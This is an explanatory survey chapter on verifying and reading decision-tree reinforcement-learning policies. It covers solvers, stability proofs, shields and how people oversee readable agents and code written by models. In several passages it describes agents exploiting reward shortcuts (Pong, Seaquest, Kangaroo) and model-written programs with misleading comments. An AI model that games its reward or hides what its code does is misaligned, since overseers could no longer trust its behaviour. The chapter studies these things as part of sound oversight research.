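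Formal verification covers every starting state in a given range at once. It requires the exact policy, including all its thresholds, and a property stated precisely enough for a computer to check, such as "from any start in this range, the pole stays within 12 degrees of upright for 200 steps". Most properties also require a model of the environment, with equations that give the next state for every state and action. A solver then looks for a counterexample, a case in which the property fails, and the property is proved if the solver can show that none exists.

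### The distance to another action

Bastani and colleagues proved three kinds of property for the trees they extracted with VIPER. Robustness is the simplest, and the only one that needs no model. It asks how much the observations can change before the policy's action changes. Take a tree with two tests:

```
x >= 2 ?
  no:  left
  yes: y >= 5 ?
         no:  left
         yes: right
```

At the point (1, 6), the tree goes left. The only leaf with another action covers the states where *x* is at least 2 and *y* is at least 5. To reach that leaf, *x* has to rise by 1 and *y* can stay the same, so the distance is 1. If a sensor misreads both numbers by less than 1, the tree still goes left. At (0, 1), *x* would have to rise by 2 and *y* by 4. Both can change at the same time, so the distance is the larger of the two changes, 4.

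At (4, 6), the tree goes right, and two leaves have the other action. Reaching the first means lowering *x* by just over 2, and reaching the second means lowering *y* by just over 1. The closer leaf counts, so the distance is 1. In general, if a leaf's box runs from *l*ᵢ to *u*ᵢ in observation *i*, its distance from state *s* is

$$d(s,\text{leaf}) = \max_i\ \max(l_i - s_i,\ s_i - u_i,\ 0)$$

and the robustness at *s* is the smallest such distance over all leaves with a different action. Bastani and colleagues compute each distance with a linear program, which would also work for oblique tests. (Their published program has "max" where it needs "min".)

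They applied this to the 769-node Pong tree at five random states, which took just under 2.9 seconds per state and gave distances from 0.5 to 2.8. The same distance applies to positions, velocities and accelerations, so 0.5 may be large for one input and small for another. Robustness also doesn't show that the action is right, since a tree that always moves the paddle up is perfectly robust.

### A proof that first failed

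Whether a policy is correct depends on the task, so proving it correct requires a model of the task. Bastani and colleagues had no equations for Atari Pong, so they wrote a simplified version of the game. In it, a ball bounces without friction off the walls, the ceiling and a paddle at the bottom, and the agent loses if the paddle misses the ball. VIPER extracted a tree with 31 nodes that kept the ball in play for all 250 steps in each of 50 test games.

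The claim that the policy never loses covers infinitely many steps, which a solver cannot check one by one, so the proof uses induction. If a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen always returns there within a fixed number of steps, each return counts as a new start and the game goes on forever. The screen is 20 units high and the ball's vertical speed is at least 1 unit per step, so 40 steps are enough for a trip down and back.

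Both the game and the tree are piecewise linear. The state space divides into regions *S*ᵢ, and within each region one linear formula gives the next state. With *Y*₀ for the states in which the ball is in the upper half, the claim is

$$\Big(s_0 \in Y_0\ \wedge\ \bigwedge_{t=1}^{40}\bigwedge_i \big(s_{t-1}\in S_i \Rightarrow s_t = \beta_i^{\top} s_{t-1}\big)\Big)\ \Rightarrow\ \bigvee_{t=1}^{40} s_t \in Y_0$$

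In words, if the ball starts in the upper half and every step follows the rules of the game and the tree, the ball returns to the upper half within 40 steps. Bastani and colleagues gave the negation of this claim to Z3, a solver that looks for numbers satisfying a combination of inequalities. Any solution Z3 finds is a game that the policy loses.

Z3 found a counterexample in which the paddle oscillates and misses a ball that starts near the edge of the screen. By examining it, the researchers found a region of states where the tree took a clearly bad action, and they added a test at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action there. Lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9 also solved the problem. After either change, Z3 proved that no counterexample remained, and every check took under 5 seconds.

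The teacher network did not lose from that starting position, but Bastani and colleagues point out that they could not tell whether it loses from others. The first repair also depended on the policy being a tree, because one new test changed the action in one region without affecting the rest of the policy.

For cart-pole, the Z3 solver took 1.5 seconds to prove that a decision tree with a single test keeps the pole up. To make this feasible, the proof used a linear approximation of the equations of motion and covered only ten steps. Each step lasts 0.02 seconds, so the guarantee covers 0.2 seconds.

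### Stability

Keeping the pole from falling is a weaker property than bringing it to rest. A policy is stable if the system settles at its target from every state in some region around that target. The first cart-pole tree was not stable, and neither was its teacher. The reward counts only steps without a fall, so a policy that rocks the pole back and forth forever gets a perfect score. Even with a different reward, the tree could not have brought the pole to rest, because its only actions were full pushes to the left or right.

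Bastani and colleagues therefore used a different teacher, a planning method from control theory called iLQR, which guarantees stability for a linear approximation near the target. The new tree has one test, and each of its two leaves computes the force with a linear formula.

The standard proof of stability uses a Lyapunov function *V*, which plays the role of energy. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else in the region, and always falling as the system moves. Take a system with one variable that changes at the rate −*x* + *x*³, and let *V* = *x*². Then *V* changes at the rate

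$$2x(-x+x^3) = -2x^2(1-x^2)$$

which is negative whenever *x* lies between −1 and 1 and is not zero. From any start in that range, the system settles at zero. Beyond it, *V* grows and the system runs away.

Cart-pole has four variables, so a suitable *V* is hard to guess. Sum-of-squares optimisation finds one automatically. It proves that a polynomial is never negative by rewriting it as a sum of squares, as in 2*x*² − 2*xy* + *y*² = *x*² + (*x* − *y*)². The solver first finds a *V* that works for a linear approximation of the dynamics near the upright position. Then, using a more accurate polynomial approximation, it searches for the largest ρ such that *V* still falls wherever *V* is at most ρ.

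This took 3.9 seconds. The region contains every state in which all four observations are within 0.03 of zero. Cart-pole episodes start with all four within 0.05, so these states make up only 13% of the starting range by volume, though the region may extend further in some directions.

Bastani and colleagues calculate the stable region by assuming that the formula in the central leaf always applies, then take the overlap between that region and the leaf's box. But a trajectory can start in the overlap and cross into the other leaf before it settles. A strict proof would use the largest set of the form "*V* at most ρ" that fits entirely inside the box.

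### From ten steps to two hundred, or forever

König and colleagues extended the cart-pole proof with reachability analysis, which follows whole sets of states:

1. Start with a box that contains all the starting states.
2. Cut it along the tree's thresholds, so that the tree takes a single action throughout each piece.
3. Apply the equations of motion to each piece and draw a new box around the result.
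4. Drop any box that lies inside another box with the same action, and repeat from step 2.

If no box contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe. The boxes drawn in step 3 are slightly too large, so the method can flag a safe policy as unsafe, but it cannot miss a failure.

They checked 21 trees extracted with VIPER, with limits of 2 to 128 leaves. They could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps, and for 20 they found actual episodes that failed. Yet all three of the best trees passed the ten-step check. The short horizon used in 2018 was therefore not enough to reveal failures that a safety proof is meant to rule out.

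*VESPA* also uses counterexamples to improve a policy. König and colleagues trace each unsafe box back ten steps and start half of the further training episodes from there. They began with trees from SYMPOL, which trains hard trees directly on reward. On average, the number of steps they could prove safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7. With the same retraining and verification but only ordinary starting states, it rose to at least 85.2. The average return fell from 496 to 423, and no run produced a proof for 200 steps, usually because the verifier ran out of memory. On a version of mountain car with continuous forces, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof that the car reaches the goal within 200 steps from every permitted start, compared with 46 of 60 without the counterexamples. Much of the gain comes from repeated retraining and checking, and the counterexamples add to it.

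Checking safety at each step can still miss a failure between steps. For example, a drone may leave its safety corridor and return before the policy next reads the sensors. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina et al., 2023) addresses this by computing sets that contain every state the system can reach between two decisions. The method represents these sets with a polynomial plus a margin of error, and splits them at the tree's thresholds only when the policy acts.

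One of their trees, which Schilling and colleagues print in the slides for the paper, amounts to a single rule:

```
if angle > -0.014 and angular velocity > -0.201:
    push right
else:
    push left
```

This is almost the program that Shahnazari and colleagues evolved for *BASIL*, with slightly different thresholds. Schilling and colleagues prove that it keeps the pole's angle within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) forever. Their text gives the 0.06 in degrees, but the equations and thresholds are in radians. The proof covers unlimited time because eventually every newly computed set lies inside the sets already found, so no new states can appear after that.

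This result is consistent with the failures that König and colleagues found, because Schilling and colleagues require only that the pole stay up, while König and colleagues also require the cart to stay on the track. A rule that doesn't use the cart's position may well balance the pole while the cart drifts off the track.

Schilling and colleagues prove that, without a time limit, no algorithm can decide for every tree whether the system reaches its goal safely, even for the simplest possible equations of motion. With a time limit the problem is decidable, but the work can grow exponentially. At every decision, each set can split into as many pieces as the tree has leaves, so a tree with three leaves could produce 59,049 sets after ten decisions. In practice, most sets cross few thresholds, and they found that the number of crossings affects the work more than the size of the tree does. A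 first attempt failed on the version of cart-pole that starts with the pole hanging down.

### Are trees still easier to verify than networks?

In 2018, Bastani and colleagues compared their robustness check for Pong with Reluplex, then a leading verifier for neural networks:

| | Tree | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Time per state | under 3 seconds | 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds; one check stopped after an hour |
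| Precision of the distance | 0.00001 | 0.1 |

The difference is large, but the comparison is flawed. The network was trained separately with a policy-gradient method and was not the tree's teacher, so the two columns describe different behaviour. The software also differed, and Kohler and colleagues object that it is hard to draw conclusions from the running times of unrelated programs. Five states are a small sample.

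The difference still has a structural cause. A decision tree has one case per leaf, so a tree with 385 leaves has 385 cases. A common kind of network unit, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so each unit has two cases and 40 units have about a trillion combinations.

Newer verifiers avoid listing most of the combinations. To check that a network keeps its action within a small range of inputs, they work roughly as follows:

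1. Compute an upper and a lower bound for each unit, layer by layer, up to the scores of the actions.
2. If the chosen action's score must exceed all the others, the check is finished.
3. Otherwise, split the problem in two, either by halving the input range or by treating the two cases of one unit separately.
4. Repeat for each half, with a graphics processor working on many of them at the same time.

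An annual competition compares these tools. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The next report (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*) lists 13 tools and 3,618 problems, on networks with up to 138 million parameters. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses the method above. The developers of the runner-up, Vibecheck, created it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

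Some of the problems concern control, including a set on the stability of neural controllers with an average time limit of about half a minute per problem. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues knew of only one way to verify the stability of a neural policy, an exhaustive search over small cells of the state space. When they tried such a search on their own decision tree, it ran for more than ten minutes and covered a region 10⁻¹⁵ times the size of the one they had proved stable. Stability questions are now routine enough to be competition problems, although a time limit doesn't show that a tool can solve them. A Pong policy with seven inputs is also small by the standards of 2026, so the 2018 times are a poor guide to how long checking it would take now.

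Most of these problems concern the network alone. Proving that a controller is safe over many steps is harder, because the network's output changes the state, which becomes its next input, and errors in the bounds can build up. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) write that existing solvers cannot yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear motion of real autonomous systems. Their method, CLIPPER, combines the network and the equations of motion for all time steps into one large calculation, so it can tighten the bounds on either part. They report significant improvements over earlier tools.

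Trees present the same difficulty, since they control the same nonlinear systems, and they add another. A network usually gives similar actions in similar states, which keeps a set of states together, but a tree can give very different actions on the two sides of a threshold. Schilling and colleagues give this as a reason why tools for neural controllers do not work on trees.

The quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, provides a closer comparison than Pong. Other researchers had already verified a neural policy for it, but they had to divide the starting states into 16 groups that took 10 to 59 minutes each, or at least 160 minutes in total. Schilling and colleagues cloned a 177-node tree from the same network and verified it for all starting states at once. This took 6.5 minutes according to their text, or 84 seconds according to their table, and either time is far shorter than the network's.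 But the tools again differed, and the tree imitates the network rather than being the same policy.

The fairest comparison would verify one policy written as both a tree and a neural network. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) does this by converting a neural controller into a tree that computes exactly the same actions, then posing the same verification problems for both. Another option is to reuse the same tasks, as *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (2024) does for ensembles, which combine the outputs of many trees. Although ensembles are hardly easier to read than networks, they may be easier to verify.

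The advantage of trees over neural networks has shrunk most for checks of a single decision, where modern tools can verify networks far larger than most control policies need. It probably persists for proofs over many steps, although the evidence comes from a few small systems.

### When the form of the policy does not matter

If the environment has a finite number of states, a verifier can check a policy without examining its internals, by recording its action in every state the agent could reach. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) verifies small neural networks this way. Language models wrote the networks' weights directly, without any training. A tool called COOL-MC records the actions, and the model checker Storm then calculates the probability that the policy satisfies a requirement.

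One task is a taxi on a grid of 25 squares that must complete two jobs without running out of fuel. Gross added a stricter requirement, that the taxi never carry a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel until both jobs are done:

$$P_{\ge 1}\big(\neg(\text{passenger} \wedge \text{fuel} < 4)\ \mathsf{U}\ \text{jobs done} = 2\big)$$

The symbol U means "until", and the subscript means the probability must be 1. In one run, the language model edited a network until the network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of states, but the network's probability of meeting the requirement was zero. Its few wrong actions were on the route that the taxi always takes. The language model repaired the network in one round after receiving the result of the check.

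A tree would have been no easier to verify in these experiments, because the limit is the size of the model. The largest model had 16,496 states. Cart-pole has infinitely many, so a verifier has to reason about whole regions of states, and the boxes into which a tree divides the state space help with that.

### Starting from a controller that is already correct

The methods so far train a policy first and then try to prove that it has some property. Control engineers can also start from the property and use a model of the system to compute a controller that satisfies it by construction, usually after dividing the state space into small cells. The result is a lookup table that may be far too long to read.

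*dtControl* (2020) turns such tables into decision trees. Its trees reproduce the table exactly, whereas VIPER's only approximate their teachers. Schilling and colleagues note that the table's safety guarantees therefore carry over to the tree without further verification.

The table often lists several permitted actions for a state, and choosing one of them makes the tree smaller but can break the guarantee. If the property only forbids dangerous states, any permitted action preserves the guarantee. But if the property requires the system to reach a goal, *dtControl 2.0* (2021) warns that the choice can violate it. For example, if a robot may wait in some state as long as it eventually moves forward, a tree that always chooses "wait" there takes only permitted actions but never reaches the goal.

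A strategy that is safe when the state space is divided into cells may still be unsafe in the real system, which moves continuously. *SOS* (2019) addresses this with a numerical method whose errors have known limits, so a strategy computed for the cells is also safe for the real system. This approach needs a good model and a state space small enough to divide. When both are available, it removes the risk that training produces a policy that later fails verification.

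### A verified program around a network

A proof does not have to cover the policy that makes most of the decisions. A shield is a component that checks each action of a neural policy and replaces the unsafe ones. With a readable program as the fallback, one form of shield is:

```
proposed = network(state)
if every possible next state after proposed is in the safe set:
    action = proposed
else:
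    action = program(state)
```

The proof has to show that the program never leaves the safe set if it starts there. The next state is then safe whichever line chooses the action, so the agent stays safe however the network behaves. The network can be any size because the proof does not depend on it.

REVEL, a method published by Anderson, Verma and colleagues in 2020, applies this idea during training. König and colleagues describe it as alternating between training a neural policy and training a symbolic policy that can be verified. REVEL resembles PROPEL, but its program is meant to keep the agent safe rather than to replace the network.

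A shield has drawbacks. König and colleagues point out that it must be provably safe and must stay in place for as long as the agent runs. In the form above, it also needs a model fast enough to consult at every step. If the safe set is much smaller than it could be, the program will often override the network's actions and lower the return. A comparison of shielded policies should therefore include how often the shield intervenes.

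### Verification time as a measure of readability

Trees are often easier to follow and to verify, so some researchers have used verification time as a measure of readability. Kohler and colleagues tested this idea on the small networks from their 2025 experiments. For each task, they generated 500 random questions of the form "is there a state in this range for which the policy chooses an action in that range?" and timed the verification when the answer was no. Verification time fell steeply as the networks became smaller and faster to compute.

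This shows that verification time agrees with Kohler and colleagues' other two measures for networks. They left trees out because trees require different software, so the result doesn't show that verification time can compare a network with a tree. Other results suggest that the measure would be misleading. The 769-node Pong tree is quick to verify but far too long to read. A short program may be easy to read but very hard to verify if it has a loop that runs for a varying number of steps.

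### Where the guarantee ends

A proof applies only to the equations given to the solver. The ten-step cart-pole proof used a linear approximation, which is good only while the pole is almost upright. The proofs by Schilling and colleagues and by König and colleagues bound the calculation errors, so they hold for the equations themselves. A real cart may still have friction or motor delay that those equations omit. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists correct and useful environment models among the open problems in verifying reinforcement learning.

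The solver can also be wrong. The 2026 competition gives a tool 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Rounding is a common cause of errors, because computers store approximations of the exact numbers used in proofs. König and colleagues round every bound outward to guard against this.

Perception is a larger gap, because the proof for Pong covers only what happens after other software has extracted positions and velocities from the screen. Robustness partly closes this gap. If the distance to another action is 0.5 and the extraction errors are always smaller than that, the tree takes the same action it would take with perfect information. But someone still has to establish that limit on the errors, which is a difficult verification problem if a neural network does the extraction. The guarantee also doesn't cover large errors, such as when the detector misses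 the ball altogether.

Finally, the property may leave out something that matters. Gross took six networks that were certain to complete two taxi jobs and checked whether they would also complete a third. Four were certain to complete it, and the other two never did. For lunar lander, Kohler and colleagues suggest checking that the policy never pushes the craft toward the ground when it is already close. A policy could pass that check and still land too fast or tip over. Kohler and colleagues regard finding a set of questions that covers every risk as an open problem.

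## Reading, correcting and overseeing the agent

A solver can check only the properties that someone has specified, but a person who reads a policy may notice other faults and can sometimes correct them by editing its text. Researchers have described several such cases, but experiments in which people work alongside an agent with a readable policy have had mixed results.

### Faults that people found by reading

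The clearest case comes from Pong. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents called SCoBots, which choose an action in steps that a person can inspect:

1. An extractor lists the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours.
2. Fixed functions compute relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
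3. A decision tree chooses the action from these relations.

A small network first learns to choose actions from the relations, and VIPER then extracts from it the decision tree that serves as the final policy. Each test in the tree checks a named relation, so a person can trace the path that led to any action.

In an ordinary Pong position, this path showed that the agent chose its move by the vertical distance between its paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. Delfosse and colleagues then found that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a small delay, so the two heights have a correlation above 99%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which makes the opponent's paddle the steadier signal. An agent that follows the paddle can therefore win ordinary games without learning to watch the ball.

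To confirm what reading the tree had suggested, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. The SCoBots fell to the level of random play, and so did ordinary networks that played from the screen, so the networks had the same fault. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a network's choice, had not revealed this. They highlighted both paddles and the ball, as expected of a sensible player, but the maps don't show how the network uses each object.

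Delfosse and colleagues stopped their agents from relying on the opponent's position by deleting the opponent from the list of objects and retraining. The new agents could play with the opponent visible or hidden. Retraining takes time, but this repair is thorough because the new policy never receives the opponent's position.

In Kangaroo, the fault was in the reward. According to the game's documentation, a mother kangaroo has to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents scored fairly high without completing the level. With an extra reward for approaching the joey, the SCoBots completed the level every time. Reading the tree mattered less here, since anyone watching a few games would have seen the kangaroo stay at the bottom.

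Marton and colleagues found a fault like the one in Pong by reading a tree that SYMPOL had trained. The task was a grid puzzle in which the agent had to get past lava to a goal, and the lava and goal stayed in the same positions throughout training. The tree solved the puzzle consistently, but its tests only made the agent follow the wall, by keeping an empty square on its left, and avoid lava. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as did neural policies. After they retrained it with random positions, the new tree detected the goal and moved the agent to it. The puzzle's designers had made it to expose this kind of failure, so Marton and colleagues knew roughly what to look for, whereas nobody had suspected the problem in Pong.

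Software can also do some of the reading. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill used a language model to search PromptPO's programs for signs that they relied on published solutions or on information they should not have had. It found a program containing a maze layout copied from public documentation. A network that had memorised the same maze would store it in its weights, where no text search could find it. A search could also miss a map that a program stores in a less obvious form, such as a list of turns.

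Researchers chose which cases to report. None of these researchers planted faults in a set of policies and counted how many a reader found, so it is unclear how often a reader would miss one.

### Correcting a policy by hand

A readable policy can sometimes be corrected without retraining. In their 2024 paper, Kohler and colleagues edited the tree programs they had extracted for Atari games. In Seaquest, the reward comes from shooting enemies, although the manual describes the goal as rescuing divers. Both the network and a 32-node program extracted from it picked up divers without bringing them to the surface. The researchers added one rule at the top of the program:

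```
if diver_0.x > 0:
    return "UP"
```

The share of cases in which the submarine saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. This figure measures rescues, not points. Anyone who edits a policy toward a goal that the reward omits needs to measure that goal separately, as this figure does, and should also check what the edit makes worse. In this case, the new rule overrides all the others because it comes first, so the submarine heads up even if an enemy is directly above it.

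Their Pong program had a milder form of the SCoBots' weakness. One of its six tests used the opponent's vertical position. When the researchers replaced `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y` in that test, the program played as well as before, and it also kept its performance in a version of the game where the opponent stands still after returning the ball.

In Tennis, no single program of up to 64 nodes could match the teacher. Kohler and colleagues knew that players change ends, so they extracted one 32-node program for each side of the net. A hand-written rule chooses between them by checking which player is higher on the screen. The combination did better than a single 64-node program.

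An edit to one branch leaves the rest of the tree unchanged, like the repair that Bastani and colleagues made after their failed proof. But a changed action can lead the agent to states it rarely visited before, where its other rules may work poorly. Every edit therefore needs new test episodes, including some in altered conditions.

### Working with an agent whose policy is visible

The researchers made these repairs themselves. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) tested whether other people benefit from seeing an agent's policy while it works. They had a person and a simulated robot build a house together in the building game Minecraft. The robot collected materials and made parts, but only the person could build. They wrote the robot's policy by hand as trees with four leaves each. One tree inferred what the person was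 doing, and another used that inference to choose the robot's action.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched the game and answered questions every two minutes. They saw either no explanation, a short phrase giving the robot's current decision, or the trees with the active path highlighted. Both kinds of explanation helped people understand how the robot made decisions, but only the trees significantly improved their predictions of what it would do next.

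In the second experiment, 30 people played with the robot, and the researchers measured how long each house took to build. The 13 slower players finished sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation, but the trees didn't speed them up. The 17 faster players took longer with explanations than without, and longer with both trees than with only the one that chose the robot's action. Paleja and colleagues think that paying attention to the explanation hindered these players more than it helped them, since the robot already behaved much as they expected.

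The researchers divided the players into two groups after seeing how fast each built alone, so the difference between the groups needs confirmation. Even the slower players had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. Participants as a whole, including those whom explanations slowed down, rated the robot as more intelligent and a better teammate when they could see its trees. Favourable ratings are therefore poor evidence that a visible policy helps people do the job.

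Both experiments used fixed policies. In Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, people could also change the policy. Fifty participants played Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. Each played four rounds in each of two kitchens, with one of five kinds of teammate:

- a tree policy that the player could edit between rounds
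- a tree policy that trained itself further between rounds and then showed the player the result
- a tree policy that the player could look at but not change
- the same tree policy, hidden from the player
- a neural policy

Comparing the third and fourth conditions is the cleanest test of whether reading the tree helps, because the teammate behaves identically in both. Seeing the tree did not measurably raise scores. But with only ten people per condition, the comparison would usually miss any difference smaller than about 1.3 standard deviations, so a moderate benefit is still possible. The trees also had only two or three leaves, so players may have worked out the teammate's behaviour by watching it.

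In the kitchen where cooks could choose whether to cooperate, players who edited the tree scored higher than those who could only look at it, and they improved over the four rounds. People who already knew decision trees improved more. In the other kitchen, where a barrier forced the cooks to pass ingredients across, editing brought no significant gain.

The neural teammate had the best results overall, although its lead over the editable tree was not significant in the first kitchen. The network was already the stronger policy before the study, scoring 403 to the tree's 315 in simulations of one kitchen and 295 to 171 in the other. The result therefore doesn't show that readability hurts a team, since the players' edits had to make up for that gap as well as adapt the tree to their own style.

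Together, the two papers suggest that a readable policy is most useful when people have time to study it and can change it. Someone who has to act at the same moment may do better with a short status message.

### Reading the policy or a copy of it

When a decision tree chooses the agent's actions, an overseer who reads the tree is reading the agent itself, except for any network that supplies the tree's inputs. If a network chooses the actions and the tree only explains them, the overseer is reading a copy of the network's policy.

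Even a tree that closely copies its teacher may not explain all of the teacher's actions. The cart-pole tree that Vasic and colleagues extracted with VIPER agreed with its teacher in 97% of states. At that rate, the tree would differ from the teacher on about 15 actions in a 500-step episode. These differences may be harmless, but they could include the action that an accident investigation needs to explain.

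A copy can also agree with the network almost everywhere but choose its actions using different information. In ordinary Pong, the ball and the opponent's paddle are nearly always at the same height. If a network bases its actions on the paddle's height, a tree fitted to those actions could test the ball's height instead and make almost the same predictions. An overseer who read that tree would wrongly conclude that the network relies on the ball. High agreement on ordinary games can't rule this out, so the overseer has to compare the copy with the network in situations where the ball and the paddle are at different heights.

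In a related argument for training trees directly, Marton and colleagues say that when extraction loses a lot of performance, nobody can be sure the tree reflects the original policy. Their objection doesn't apply when the extracted tree replaces the network.

Some systems also use a language model to explain the agent's behaviour in words. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), the language model bases its explanation on a tree that imitates the agent. The paper reports how accurately its trees imitate the agents, but this accuracy doesn't account for mistakes the language model may make in describing the tree.

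People are not good at noticing when an explanation has not helped them. For *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained neural agents to pursue four goals in *Ms. Pac-Man*: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. They asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of its behaviour. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

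| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in training | 53.0% |
| Text and chart of the rewards the agent expects | 34.9% |
| Sentence stating the next action | 28.7% |
| Map of the most influential parts of the screen | 22.5% |

When participants saw the map, they most often said that the agent that was trying to die wanted to eat dots. Participants were often overconfident, and when they saw the sentence about the next action, their more confident answers were less accurate. Their ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with how often they were right. None of the explanations was a tree, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would do with one. But it suggests that overseers should not count their own sense of understanding an agent as a check.

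### Microscope AI

When a tree or program replaces its teacher, the network serves only as a source of knowledge. A proposal from AI safety called microscope AI rests on a similar idea. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes it in two steps:

1. Train a model to predict some data. Use transparency tools, which reveal what happens inside a network, to check that the model isn't performing any optimisation, such as searching for ways to reach a goal.
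2. Use the same tools to find out what the model has learned about the data, and let people use this knowledge in their own decisions.

The model never acts, which avoids some of the dangers of building a powerful agent. But according to the overview, prediction and optimisation probably can't be clearly separated. A model that can predict the best action for someone in a given situation probably has to search for that action. The overview also acknowledges that human knowledge alone won't be enough for tasks that need fine motor control, or for large numbers of small decisions that would be too expensive to have people make. It suggests that people might use what they learn to build other, safer systems for such tasks.

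An extracted controller is a small example of such a system. Cart-pole requires a decision every 0.02 seconds, far too often for a person to work through a list of rules, but a tree can apply the same rules in time. The parallel is inexact because the teacher is a policy trained to earn reward, and extraction includes no check for optimisation inside it. Safety depends on using the teacher only in training and then inspecting the student. Extraction can also pass on the teacher's faults. The SCoBots tree for Pong still followed the opponent's paddle, though people could now see it doing so.

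*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats microscope AI as a way to make scientific discoveries, but notes that most scientists can't use it yet because it takes expertise in machine learning, interpretability and the scientific field itself. A tree with named inputs takes less expertise to read. Kohler and colleagues had an agricultural expert check their fertiliser program, and the inputs it relied on matched established principles. The program copied a schedule designed by a human expert, so the check confirmed existing knowledge and did not uncover anything a network had discovered.

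### Language-model agents and the code they write

Many of today's autonomous agents are language models. A decision tree needs a fixed list of named inputs and a fixed set of actions, but a coding agent's input can include instructions, source files, error messages and web pages, and its output can be almost any text. No short tree could describe how such an agent behaves. A tree might imitate one narrow decision, such as whether the agent asks permission before deleting a file, but it would only be a copy and wouldn't explain the cases where the agent decides differently.

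Readable policies are a better fit for the controllers that such agents write. These controllers run without a language model, so people can oversee them through a form of code review. Someone who has read the complete program, including the functions it calls, has seen everything that chooses the actions.

Length is one obstacle to reading an agent's policy. In the studies of people working with readable agents, the largest trees anyone could build had 16 leaves, while the rock-paper-scissors and poker programs of Hennes and colleagues have hundreds of lines. Size in bytes, the measure Kohler and colleagues proposed, can also understate the work of reading a program whose behaviour depends on data. To predict how PromptPO's grid-world programs will move, a reviewer needs both the planning code and the estimates of how the world works that the code takes from earlier episodes.

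Names and comments can mislead. Consider this invented fragment of a Pong program:

```
ball_y = enemy.y             # height of the ball
if player.y > ball_y + 4:
    return "UP"
```

Anyone who trusts the name and the comment will think the paddle follows the ball. Ordinary test games would not reveal the mistake, because the ball and the opponent are nearly always at the same height. A reviewer can catch it by tracing each name back to the line that sets it, or testing the program with an opponent that stands still.

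Mistaken comments also occur in real programs, including the poker program and the Pong program from *Code to Control*. Hennes and colleagues describe their policies as "fully interpretable" and point to the commented source code. Their prompt can include a request for detailed comments and a description of the intended strategy. Such comments describe what the code was intended to do, which may differ from what it does. A reviewer could therefore remove the comments, work out what the program does, and then compare that with the model's description.

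The amount of code may be the hardest problem. Zhang and colleagues had their coding agent build three policies for each of 16 online tasks and 26 tasks with recorded data. That makes 126 finished policies, not counting earlier drafts or the runs in which they withheld the source code. If each policy took an hour to review carefully, reviewing them all would take more than three working weeks. Running the model cost at most about $17 per online task, so reviewing the code could easily cost more than generating it.

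Zhang and colleagues also show how to test an interpretation of a program's code against recorded data. In one task, a policy steers a ball through a maze and earns reward for as long as the ball stays near the goal, so a good policy should brake when the ball starts to drift away. They selected recorded situations in which the ball was inside the goal area but moving away from its centre. The program pushed against the ball's motion in 99.87% of them, while the recorded actions did so in 28.64%. A reviewer can turn any interpretation of the code into a test like this, and software can repeat the test on every later version.

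A language model can do part of the review, as in the PromptPO audit. The overseer then relies on the judgement of a model whose own policy nobody can read, so it makes sense to plant known faults and count how many the model finds. None of the 2026 papers on model-written policies measured how many faults human reviewers would find either.

Reviewing the controller's code also doesn't examine the coding agent that wrote it. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the agent worked without human intervention. The finished controller doesn't record what the agent did along the way, and it can't show what the agent will do on its next task. If the agent may change the controller after approval, each new version needs its own review. Even a one-word change can matter, such as replacing `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y` in the Pong program.
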